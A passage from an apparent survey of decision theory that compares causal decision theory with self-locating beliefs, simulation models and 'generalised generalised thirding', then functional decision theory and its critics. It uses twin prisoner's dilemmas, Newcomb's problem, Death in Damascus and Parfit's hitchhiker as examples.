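Theodora therefore behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she woke, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. If Dorothea adopts this model, she counts seven instances of herself: three simulations at each of Theodora's two wakings, and Dorothea herself. Thirding then gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the simulations.

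Under CDT, she then works out what cooperating would cause in each position. If she is herself, it costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her vote matters only when the other two simulations at that waking split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, it raises the probability that Theodora cooperates at that waking by 2/3. Theodora must also cooperate at the other waking, which has probability F(p), before Dorothea gets the 3. Multiplying these together gives a gain of 4p(1 − p)F(p), so the overall gain from cooperating is

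6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is one seventh of the slope of V, just as the theorem about exact copies implies for seven instances.

| Probability of cooperating | Value of the policy | CDT gain from cooperating | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −0.29 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | −0.29 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, but so are always defecting and the worst policy, which is to cooperate with probability 0.36. Always defecting is ratifiable for the same reason that never pressing the button was. If Dorothea expects every instance to defect, she expects the other two votes to agree, so hers can't change the result. If she expects every instance to cooperate, her vote still can't change the result, and she would rather have the 2 for defecting. She has a causal reason to cooperate only when the votes are random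 enough for hers to matter.

She is also more likely to settle on a poor policy than an agent facing the button. If she adjusts her expected probability of cooperating in the direction that CDT recommends, she reaches 0.88 from any starting point above 0.36 but ends up always defecting from any point below 0.36. With the button, only starting points below about 0.0005 led to the poor policy.

### Which kinds of twin fit a simulation model?

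The majority-vote model works because F has the right mathematical form. If Theodora samples a fixed number of Dorothea's actions and responds to what she sees, each possible sample has a probability that is a product of *p*'s and (1 − p)'s. Her overall probability of cooperating is a sum of these products, each weighted by how likely she is to cooperate after that sample. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model exists if and only if the dependence function can be written as a polynomial of this kind, with no negative coefficients. F looks as though it fails because of the −4/3, but it can also be written as

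(5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

When there are only two actions, simulation can reproduce almost any polynomial in *p* that stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever *p* does. A twin who cooperates with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*) breaks this rule. She never cooperates with someone who always defects, but always cooperates with someone who tosses a fair coin. No number of simulations can reproduce this behavior. However many times she samples the coin-tosser's actions, they might all be "defect" by chance. She would then have to defect, because someone who always defects would produce the same sample, so she could not be certain to cooperate with the coin-tosser.

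A second version of the story also has no exact model. Dorothea now takes a drug that has a 20% chance of confusing her, in which case she chooses at random. If she would cooperate with probability *p* when unconfused, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1 overall. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both wakings with this same overall probability, so at each waking Theodora's probability is

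F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

The value of Dorothea's policy is 2.1 + 0.8p, so she does best to cooperate whenever she is unconfused. But a square root is not a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations gives exactly this dependence.

### Closer and closer approximations

Theodora can get around the problem by approximating the square root. At each waking, she runs *N* simulations and uses the fraction that cooperate in place of *p*. If three out of four simulations cooperate, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. As *N* grows, the fraction approaches *p*, so her probability of cooperating approaches √(0.8*p* + 0.1). This method works for any continuous dependence function, meaning one without sudden jumps, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the original one.

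With *N* simulations at each waking, Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 1/(2N + 1), and her expected gain from cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1). This gain is positive for all large *N*, so always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy. However, both numbers shrink towards zero as the model improves. With 100 simulations at each waking, she is more than 99% sure that she is a simulation, and she expects to gain only about 0.004 by cooperating.

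The results also depend on which approximations one uses. Cooper and colleagues show that a badly chosen series of approximations can get ever closer to the true function while adding tiny ripples to it. Each ripple creates a new flat spot, and in a simple enough problem every flat spot is a ratifiable policy. Placing the ripples carefully can make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. The best policies are better candidates for the right answer, because every series of approximations has ratifiable policies that converge on them.

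### A model that is accurate only nearby

CDT with thirding depends only on the slope of V at the policy the agent expects to follow, so a simulation model needs to be accurate only for small changes to that policy. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. She can then model Theodora as running a single simulation at each waking. If the simulation cooperates, Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949, and if it defects, Theodora cooperates with probability 0.527. These two probabilities give the correct value and slope of F at *p* = 1.

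Dorothea now gives credence 1/3 to being herself and 2/3 to being one of the two simulations. As herself she loses 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 by cooperating, because the drug leaves her in control only 80% of the time. As a simulation, she raises the probability of two cooperative choices by 0.4, which is worth 1.2. Her expected gain is therefore

2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 = about 0.27

so the best policy is ratifiable.

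The model is wrong about policies further from Dorothea's own. It implies that if she always defected, Theodora would cooperate with probability 53% at each waking, when the true figure is 32%. Cooper and colleagues reply that a CDT agent only needs to know what would follow from a single act given the policy she has, not from a completely different policy. She also has to accept that a different policy would have come with different simulations, although her choice doesn't cause the simulations to be as they are. Local models of this kind exist exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every point.

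### Generalised generalised thirding

The last construction treats Theodora's wakings as positions that Dorothea might occupy, without using simulations. The questions are then how much credence she should give these positions and what her action would do there. Cooper and colleagues call their extension "generalised generalised thirding", or GGT, because ordinary thirding is also called generalised thirding.

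Each other party gets a weight, ρ, and a transformation function, τ. Here τ(C) is the probability that Theodora cooperates at a waking if Dorothea occupies that position and chooses to cooperate, and τ(D) is the probability if she chooses to defect. Now suppose Dorothea moves her policy a small fraction ε of the way towards always cooperating, or the same fraction towards always defecting. The weight and the transformation function must satisfy

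Towards cooperating: F changes by about ερ(τ(C) − F(p))

Towards defecting: F changes by about ερ(τ(D) − F(p))

where the error shrinks faster than ε does. In other words, Theodora's policy moves ρ times as fast as Dorothea's, and τ gives the point it moves towards. Dorothea's credence in being at a position is proportional to the expected number of times it occurs, as in ordinary thirding, multiplied by its weight.

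For the square-root example, Theodora can have a weight of 2, with

τ(C) = (0.3 + 0.6p)/√(0.8p + 0.1)

τ(D) = (0.1 + 0.6p)/√(0.8p + 0.1)

Dorothea's own position also needs a weight, because the drug means that she doesn't always do what she chooses. It can be 1, with cooperation succeeding 90% of the time and defection leading to cooperation 10% of the time. Theodora wakes twice, so the weights add up to 5, and Dorothea gives credence 1/5 to being herself and 4/5 to being at one of Theodora's wakings. Cooperating at one of these wakings raises the probability of two cooperative choices by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain is

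4/5 × 0.6 − 1/5 × 1.6 = 0.16

Cooper and colleagues instead give Dorothea's own position a weight of 0.8 and assume that in that position she does whatever she chooses. The resulting credences are 1/6 and 5/6, and the gain is 1/6. The weight doesn't quite fit their own definition, because it implies that Dorothea could raise her 90% chance of cooperating by moving her policy towards cooperation even when she already chooses to cooperate every time. This error doesn't change the sign of the gain or affect their general result.

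That result says that if the dependence function is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable for CDT with GGT if and only if its value in advance doesn't slope upward towards any action. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore ratifiable. The reason is that Theodora's weight has two opposite effects. Doubling it doubles how much her wakings count in Dorothea's credences before they are scaled to add up to 1, but it also halves the difference between τ(C) and τ(D). The product of the weight and this difference is always the slope of F. Changing the weights can make the gain from cooperating larger or smaller, but never turn a gain into a loss. At *p* = 1, the three treatments of the square-root example compare as follows:

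| Treatment | Credence in being Dorothea | CDT gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations at each waking | 1/201 | About 0.004 |
| One simulation at each waking, accurate near *p* = 1 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| GGT with weights of 1 and 2 | 1/5 | 0.16 |

In each row, dividing the gain by the credence gives about 0.8, the slope of V.

Any simulation model gives a set of GGT beliefs, with the number of simulations as the weight. But a set of GGT beliefs can't always be turned into a simulation model with the same number of simulations as its weight. If a twin cooperates with probability 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴), a weight of 2 is enough at *p* = 1/2, but no model that runs an average of two simulations or fewer matches both this probability and its slope there.

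### Poisoned wine

All of these methods require a dependence function without jumps. To show that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable, Cooper and colleagues imagine an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor worked out whether there was any chance she would drink it, and poisoned it if there was. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. Her best policy is never to drink, because if there were any chance of her drinking, the wine would be poisoned.

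Suppose she expects never to drink. If she is the agent with the bottle, the wine is safe and drinking it would gain her 1. If she is somehow in the predictor's position, it makes no difference whether she poisons the wine, since nobody will drink it. So any credence in being the agent with the bottle gives her a reason to drink, and never drinking isn't ratifiable.

This rules out every theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two modest conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent might exist, she gives some credence to being that copy and thinks that her choice affects what it does. Second, she gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. GGT meets both. An agent could escape the argument by violating the second condition, for example by worrying that the wine she is holding is poisoned even though her own policy guarantees that it is safe.

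Dropping the second condition causes trouble in other cases. Cooper and colleagues consider problems in which the dependence function is a staircase with very small steps, making it almost indistinguishable from the function for an exact copy. They show that a theory that always ratified the best policy in these problems would also have to ratify every policy that randomises, however much worse than the best it was.

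The wine example needs a predictor who can distinguish an agent who never drinks from one who drinks once in a trillion times. He couldn't do this by watching any fixed number of simulations, but he might by reading her program and calculating the probabilities directly. With a less sensitive predictor, the conflict disappears. Suppose he poisons the wine with probability 1,000*p*, capped at 1, where *p* is her probability of drinking. Her best policy is then to drink about once in 202,000 times. At that probability, the gain from drinking as the agent exactly balances the harm from encouraging the poisoning.

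### When the twins' random choices are linked

The other requirement is that all the instances randomise independently once their policies are fixed. The counterexample is the problem of the two boxes and the hidden $3. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses this problem to show that an agent who follows CDT will voluntarily take a bet that loses money on average. If the agent and her simulation can randomise independently, she can pay $1 and pick a box at random. She finds the $3 half the time, for an average profit of $0.50, and this policy is ratifiable. If their random choices always match, her best policy is to take neither box, but an agent who follows CDT would reject it.

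Dropping the ratifiability requirement doesn't help. Cooper and colleagues show that under CDT the agent should pay for a box whatever she expects to do, because if she is the simulation, she never has a reason to prefer taking neither.

If the predictor can read the agent's program, one could treat her as choosing a whole policy, which the predictor feeds directly into the dependence function, rather than as one of several samples. Cooper and colleagues test this approach on a version of the two-box problem where the predictor runs four simulations and hides the $3 only if all four do the same thing. The agent's best policy is to take a box about 5% of the time, choosing one box nearly four times as often as the other. But she would then always want to switch to the box she chooses less often. If she is at the real boxes, the money is more likely to be in that one. If she is the prediction,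 she wants the predictor to expect that choice so that he puts the money in the box she usually takes. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable on this approach, though it is if she treats herself as one sample among four.

### Are these beliefs about where Dorothea is?

The absent-minded driver could check his credences by counting. Over many trips with the best policy, three out of every five junctions he comes to are first junctions. Dorothea has nothing like this to count, because we are told only that the sisters reason alike, not that Theodora runs simulations. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each waking and ignored the result, Dorothea's credence in being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but F, V and the set of ratifiable policies would stay the same. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can keep adding such simulations, so every problem that has one such set of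 beliefs has infinitely many. In the square-root example, the choice of weights can give Dorothea any credence strictly between 0 and 1 in being herself.

If Dorothea thinks she may be a simulation that ends when Theodora has counted the votes, she should have a view on how likely she is to see the next morning. The dependence function doesn't determine whether that probability is 1/7, 1/9 or something else. If Theodora were a computer that really ran three simulations at each waking, there would be a fact about how many instances there were, and the thirder's answer would be 6/7. Without that fact, Dorothea can calculate what to do but has no reason to choose one credence over another.

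All the permitted beliefs agree about whether cooperating has a positive gain, so a defender could say that the choice of exact credences matters no more than the choice between feet and metres. But the beliefs agree because they all reproduce the slope of V, which Dorothea can calculate from F without wondering who she is. V is an evidential quantity, since it conditions on her policy and counts everything correlated with it, and Cooper and colleagues describe it as EDT's version of value in advance. If her beliefs have no support apart from F, the causal calculation restates EDT's advice about policies and gives her no separate reason to follow it.

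Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, though cautious. They say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, "not simply for good policies themselves", and they don't let the beliefs depend on the payoffs, so Dorothea can't decide that she is probably a simulation just because a longer prison sentence is at stake. But their wish for a good recommendation does influence which beliefs they allow. They let her give credence to being in positions where she would see something different, such as that of a twin whose shoes are a different color, partly because CDT might otherwise reject the best policy.

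Dorothea's goals are another problem for GGT. In the GGT calculation, she is 80% sure that she is at one of Theodora's wakings, yet she still wants only what is good for Dorothea, whereas Theodora wants a short sentence for herself. So the person Dorothea imagines being is in Theodora's situation but has Dorothea's desires. This is less strange if Theodora is simulating her, since a faithful simulation of Dorothea would have Dorothea's goals, but GGT was meant to make such simulations unnecessary.

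Neal's defence of one-boxing relies on conscious simulations, and he does not extend it to ordinary prisoner's dilemmas. In his 2026 paper he argues that these dilemmas, on the usual assumptions about what the players want, resemble cases where two-boxing is correct, and that CDT is right to recommend defecting. *Operationalizing FDT* says twins should cooperate but requires a decision theory to get the right answer "for the right reason". This requirement counts against Dorothea's adopting a credence of 6/7 only because her sister tends to choose as she does.

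## Newcomb's problem with the algorithm's output as a cause

Suppose the agent is certain that she is the real person at the boxes. If her reasoning had reached another conclusion, the predictor's forecast would also have been different, provided he forecasts choices by working out where people's reasoning leads. Several authors have built decision theories on this idea. These theories treat her choice as a cause of the prediction without changing her beliefs about who she is.

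### The algorithm's output as a node

In the graph that a CDT agent uses, her disposition influences both her act and the prediction, and she intervenes on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) replaces the disposition with the output of the agent's decision algorithm, the procedure that turns her beliefs and goals into a choice, and she intervenes on that output instead. One arrow runs from the output to her act, because her body does what the algorithm selects, and another runs to the prediction, because the predictor works out the same output. The prediction still determines what is in box B.

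Which algorithm the agent runs is a physical fact about her brain, while what it returns for a given input is a logical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the website Arbital, draws the two facts as separate nodes. The state of her mind at seven in the morning and the output of her algorithm both influence the prediction and her decision at eight. To forecast her choice, the predictor has to find out which algorithm she runs and then work out what it returns.

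As before, the agent can write the probability of each case as a product:

P(output) × P(act | output) × P(prediction | output)

Intervening on the act would delete the middle factor and leave box B equally likely to be full whatever she did. Intervening on the output deletes the first factor and keeps the other two. If the predictor is 99% accurate,

P(full | do(output = one-box)) = 0.99

P(full | do(output = two-box)) = 0.01

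For a perfect predictor, these probabilities are 1 and 0. The values are therefore:

| Predictor's accuracy | Output is one-box | Output is two-box | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

At 99% accuracy, these values are the same as those EDT gives, and those CDT gives for a binding contract signed the day before. But the agent calculates them when she faces the boxes, without a contract and without conditioning on her act. Her initial probability for each output drops out of the calculation, so she could work out the value of one-boxing even if she were certain that she would two-box, which an EDT agent with the same certainty could not do.

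An agent who follows this reasoning will soon be almost sure that she will one-box, and so about 99% sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this confidence gives her no reason to take both boxes, because it depends on her algorithm's output. When she imagines taking both, she has to imagine her algorithm returning "two-box", and in that case box B would probably be empty.

She holds fixed whether the predictor makes an error. A perfect predictor never makes one, so one-boxing does better in every case she considers. Causal decision theorists hold fixed the contents of box B instead, so for them two-boxing dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every way of imagining alternatives has its own dominance principle, so dominance can't settle which way is right.

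### Moving every instance at once

Intervening on the algorithm's output changes both the choice and the prediction, so the agent doesn't have to weight two separate effects by her credence that she is a simulation. This reasoning doesn't require the predictor to have created a conscious copy of her, or require her to care about anyone else's money.

Treating the algorithm's output as a cause changes the answer in several earlier cases. Each selfish twin now compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 2 for defecting, because no output makes one twin cooperate and the other defect. The three deterministic instances with the green button compare $997 with $0 and press, although no single press would have been worthwhile on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar election in which each of ten people can spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. CDT agents stay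 at home unless they already expect the others to vote, but FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote, and each gains $999,000.

Partial similarity is harder for FDT. Dorothea and Theodora, the bank-robbing twins, don't run the same algorithm, and Theodora's choice follows Dorothea's only loosely. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) allow that a twin may run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, but they leave how to measure similarity to future work. The self-locating beliefs that Cooper and colleagues constructed for Dorothea at least allowed her to do a calculation.

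### The formula

In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, FDT values an act *a* as follows:

FDT: W(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × u(o)

Here *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for her graph of causal and logical dependence, and *x* for her observations. The variable FDT(P, G, x) represents her algorithm's output for those inputs. The formula differs from CDT's only in what is inside the do-operator.

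The formula refers to itself, since it includes a variable for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. This is harmless, because she can use a name for the answer before she knows it, as someone doing algebra does with *x*. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a more general operator for supposing any logical sentence true and adjusting everything else to match. With it, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody knows how to define such an operator, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her output. They say that working out this graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

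Only one output is logically possible for a given algorithm and input, so at least one of the agent's two hypothetical cases is impossible. Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why she couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes, which is possible. That would be enough for a predictor who examined her, because he would have examined a different kind of chooser. But a supposition about her alone would leave a twin in another room unchanged, so to change the twin too, she has to suppose something about the algorithm they share. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different algorithm, because she would still have to imagine every prediction of her actual algorithm changing to match.

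### What the agent controls

FDT belongs to a group of theories that place the agent upstream of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues describe them as causalist, or perhaps "pseudo-causalist", because according to each, one-boxing influences the contents of box B in a more than evidential sense. The theories differ on what the agent controls.

In Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the agent still chooses an act. Drescher argues that an act can be a means to an end without causing it. On this view, the agent takes one box for the sake of the million, although taking the box doesn't put the money there. This link between means and end takes the place of causation in CDT.

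In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), the agent controls a logical fact, the output of her algorithm. The theory uses ordinary causal graphs but lets some nodes stand for logical facts. A logical fact has no date, so it can influence both yesterday's prediction and today's act. According to Arbital, nobody has a general method for building graphs with such nodes, and it's unclear whether the theory can handle anything more complicated than running the same algorithm in two places.

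FDT is a successor to timeless decision theory. In FDT, subjunctive dependence is the relation between the output and whatever computes the same function. Its developers prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which specifies an action for each thing she might observe. As far as they can tell, choosing a policy instead of an action makes a difference only in some problems with several agents. In a 2020 journal article, Soares and Levinstein explain that, under FDT, an agent with a twin controls the output of her own algorithm and, because her twin runs the same algorithm, also controls the output of her twin's.

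Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) puts a psychological state at the top of the graph instead of a logical fact. Spohn calls this state the agent's "decision situation", which consists of her beliefs, desires and intentions. It causes both her act and, because the predictor reads it, the prediction. An ordinary decision model takes the decision situation as given, but Spohn's "reflexive" model includes the fact that decision situations cause acts, so the agent can assess what each situation would lead to.

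Spohn applies the same model to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays someone a million dollars for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. She gets the money whether or not she drinks, so tomorrow she will have no causal reason to drink. Spohn argues that a causal decision theorist can still drink the toxin and take one box, although he notes in *Dependency Equilibria* that he had been a "fervent defender" of two-boxing since 1978.

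All the arrows in Spohn's graph represent ordinary causal relations, so Spohn can claim that one-boxing is rational "without assuming causal mystery". But by the time the agent reaches the boxes, the state that the predictor read is in the past. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would have been good to have a different state of mind yesterday, and ask how that bears on what to do today. FDT avoids this difficulty by having the agent control the output of an algorithm, which has no date, but it has to treat a mathematical fact as though it could vary.

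### Which theory imagines the impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT fails because it asks the agent to imagine impossible interventions. Suppose a CDT agent has taken both boxes against a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. To work out what would have happened had she one-boxed, she holds the prediction fixed and concludes that she would have left with nothing, so she has imagined a perfect predictor making a mistake. They add that she imagines changing her act without changing what her algorithm returns. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

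Their strongest example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978. Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicts perfectly, and he has already written in his appointment book which city he will visit. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Under FDT, she recognises that if her algorithm's output were different, the entry in the book would be different too. She will die in either city, so she stays and saves $1,000.

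A CDT agent treats the entry as fixed. If she expects to stay in Damascus, she thinks Death will be there and wants to flee, but if she expects to flee, she wants to stay. Her beliefs are stable only when she thinks she is 50.05% likely to stay. CDT then assigns each city a value of $499,500, though she knows she will die in whichever she chooses.

Now someone offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1, which Death can't predict. If she lets it choose the city, she has a real 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $499,499 after the cost of travel and the coin. If she follows CDT, she calculates that she is a dollar better off without the coin, so she declines it and dies. Under FDT, she buys the coin, because the best she can do without it is worth $0.

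When the coin is on offer, the gap between a CDT agent's beliefs and her calculations leads her to turn down a real chance of survival. A defender can reply, as with the twins, that the value CDT assigns to each city is not a forecast of what she will get. That reply is harder to accept here, because she relies on those values when she refuses the coin. But Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

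Schwarz also rejects the charge about impossible interventions. He says that when we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, we imagine that her decision function returns "one-box". The output and the act change together, and only the earlier prediction stays the same. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this is possible, because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. This answers the comparison with the broken calculator. It doesn't help with a perfect predictor or an identical program given the same inputs, since the problem then rules out a mismatch.

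FDT has its own problem with impossible cases, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz objects that if an algorithm in fact returns "one-box", one could prove that if it returned "two-box", box B would be empty, and also that the box would hold a million dollars or a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that both theories use impossible cases, but reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though each conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. This comparison fits an agent who is still deliberating, because she doesn't yet know which output is impossible. It helps less with an agent who is almost certain of her answer but still needs to know what would happen if she gave the other one.

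### Letting causation follow the evidence

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) redefines causation without adding a node for the algorithm. He proposes that an event depends causally on an act if an expert, advising the agent from the agent's own position as she deliberates, would give the event a different probability on the assumption that she performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, box B is more likely to be full if she one-boxes, so on this definition her choice influences what is in the box, even though the predictor settled its contents earlier. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as EDT does.

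Price supports this with an analogy to chance. Suppose God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin, paying $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. A bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25 according to the coin's chances, but $1 and $49.50 according to Satan's evidence.

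David Lewis held that evidence of this kind should override an agent's beliefs about chances. One could then say that the chance of tails was never 50%, or that it was 50% but rational belief departs from chance in this strange case. Either way, the agent should bet on tails. Price thinks the same goes for causation. One can say that one-boxing causes the million to be there, or keep the usual notion of causation and admit that CDT gives bad advice in Newcomb's problem. He thinks Lewis was wrong to keep both the usual notion and CDT.

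Price also describes a version of Newcomb's problem without a predictor. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. Satan says that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. On Price's account, the agent influences the coin and should take one box. FDT, as published, tells her to take both, because the coin doesn't compute her algorithm or anything like it, so her graph has no arrow from the algorithm's output to the coin. Price counts the agent as influencing whatever her choice is evidence for when she deliberates, whereas FDT requires something in the world that carries out or represents her reasoning.

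Even so, Price doesn't want every correlation to count as causation. He thinks that if a gene makes people both smoke and get cancer, a clear-headed agent shouldn't treat her own decision to smoke as evidence that she has the gene.

### Is this still causation?

A causal decision theorist may say that these proposals are no longer about causation. On this view, causes are events, and an experimenter can test their effects. For example, he could wait until the predictor had filled the boxes and then toss a coin to decide which boxes each person takes. The people assigned to two-boxing would end up $1,000 richer on average than those assigned to one-boxing, because the predictions had nothing to do with the coin. No experimenter can vary an algorithm's output in this way, because an algorithm has only one output for each input.

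Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as just one kind of subjunctive dependence, and their theory requires no physical backward causation from the choice to the earlier prediction. The objection is therefore partly about words. Price expects many readers to see his own proposal as a verbal trick, because calling a relation causal can't make an irrational act rational. He cites the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that in very strange circumstances people might reasonably act for the sake of something in the past. Dummett called the relation "quasi-causation" but still thought it could guide action.

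Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares word their claims. If box B is in fact empty, then in ordinary English, the agent would get an empty box if she took only that one. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though she would get a million. Schwarz grants that the sentence can be read their way when the predictor is very reliable, but thinks the ordinary reading is more natural. How much money one-boxers tend to make has no bearing on what the English sentence means. Schwarz recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares stop making claims about what would happen if she took one box, and say only that she should choose by asking what would happen if FDT recommended it.

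Stated this way, the theory tells the agent to ask about something other than her act, so it no longer disagrees with CDT about what an act would bring about. Its defenders then need to explain why the answer should matter to her. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claim that agents who ask this question do better.

### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine learning that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They say this would be good news, because FDT agents get more of what they want. It would be odd if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children to keep them from learning the correct theory and becoming poorer.

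Schwarz doubts that FDT agents do better in any sense that both sides accept. Given what is already in the boxes, an agent gets $1,000 more by following CDT. If we also count the situations an agent is likely to face, FDT agents often do better, since they more often face a full box. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account, but which agent to build depends on the environment. If somebody gave good options to CDT agents and bad ones to FDT agents, the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

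Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such environments as unfair. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem, not on which theory led to it. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. They say they have found no fair problem in which a rival theory does better than FDT.

Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of box B, which the agent can't affect. FDT does better only if "depends" means roughly what FDT's supporters mean by it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness. In their example, someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while other agents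 may win. The punishment depends only on behavior, yet the problem seems unfair to the FDT agent, and it's unclear how to state the equivalent problem for a CDT agent.

Schwarz also offers a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse without anyone punishing them. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a good chance he didn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, which makes him miserable. A CDT agent in his position would not have children and would live a better life.

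A commenter replied that the story would be inconsistent if every ancestor had faced this problem and matched his son's choice exactly. If the match is only probable, the commenter added, FDT makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the probable version, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. The commenter was counting the people who might never have been born, while Schwarz counted only people who were already facing the choice, and adding up payoffs can't settle which group to count.

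### Why causes matter to a choice

The defenders' best reply appeals to why decision theorists took an interest in causation, rather than to payoffs. These theorists wanted to know which facts depend on what an agent chooses. If some facts depend on her choice without being effects of her act, then a theory that counts only effects leaves out something she has reason to care about. According to Soares and Levinstein, EDT mistakenly counts spurious correlations as relevant to a decision, while CDT dismisses relevant ones as spurious.

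Price replies to the objection by asking causal decision theorists to explain why causation, as they understand it, should guide choice. He imagines a man who keeps betting on heads despite Satan's evidence, keeps losing, and insists that the winners are irrational because they gave up an equal chance of a larger prize. Price thinks two-boxers sound much the same when they tell a millionaire that she irrationally gave up $1,000. They can answer that the $1,000 was there for her to take, but this assumes that she would still have got the million if she had taken both boxes, which Price disputes.

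Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the objection that nobody can control a mathematical fact. They argue that if an agent can control her act in a deterministic world, where only one act is possible, she can also control her algorithm's output, much as Carlsmith argued for the twins. This is a good answer if the objection is only that the output is already settled. But it gives her no more reason to think of herself as choosing the output than as choosing the act.

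The reply also works for any relation put in place of causation, so Drescher, Spohn, Price and the supporters of FDT could all use it, though they disagree about which relation makes a choice matter. CDT has a developed method for finding causes through observation and experiment, but FDT has no comparable method for finding what depends on an algorithm's output. Two supporters of FDT could therefore agree on every physical fact about the predictor but draw different graphs and take different numbers of boxes.

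## Parfit's hitchhiker and the known bomb

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses, unlike in Newcomb's problem. She is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive, and he will have no way to make her pay. In *Operationalizing FDT*, the rescue is worth 1,000 to her, the payment costs her 1, and she gets 0 if he leaves her in the desert. Suppose she is now at a cash machine in town. Should she pay?

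Under CDT, she shouldn't pay, because paying now can't cause a rescue that has already happened. She shouldn't pay under EDT either, because given that she is in town, the news that she paid would only mean that she was 1 worse off. A driver who predicts this leaves followers of both theories to die. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same proportions, with a fare of $1,000, a life worth $1,000,000 and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy. A hitchhiker who follows either theory and knows how she reasons can't honestly promise to pay, and she can't count on getting away with a lie.

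They also argue that the hitchhiker faces the same choice as an agent in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. Leaving it corresponds to paying the driver, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that morality makes paying the driver more appealing, since refusing means betraying someone who saved your life. A hitchhiker who felt that she owed him the money would have a reason to pay that had nothing to do with prediction, so the puzzle has to assume that she cares only about the rescue and the fare.

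### Seeing a result of one's own output

On FDT's graph, the agent intervenes on the answer to "Does my algorithm pay?" Arrows run from this answer to her action at the cash machine and to the driver's prediction, which determines whether she reaches town. The fact that she is in town, which she has already observed, is therefore downstream of the output she is choosing.

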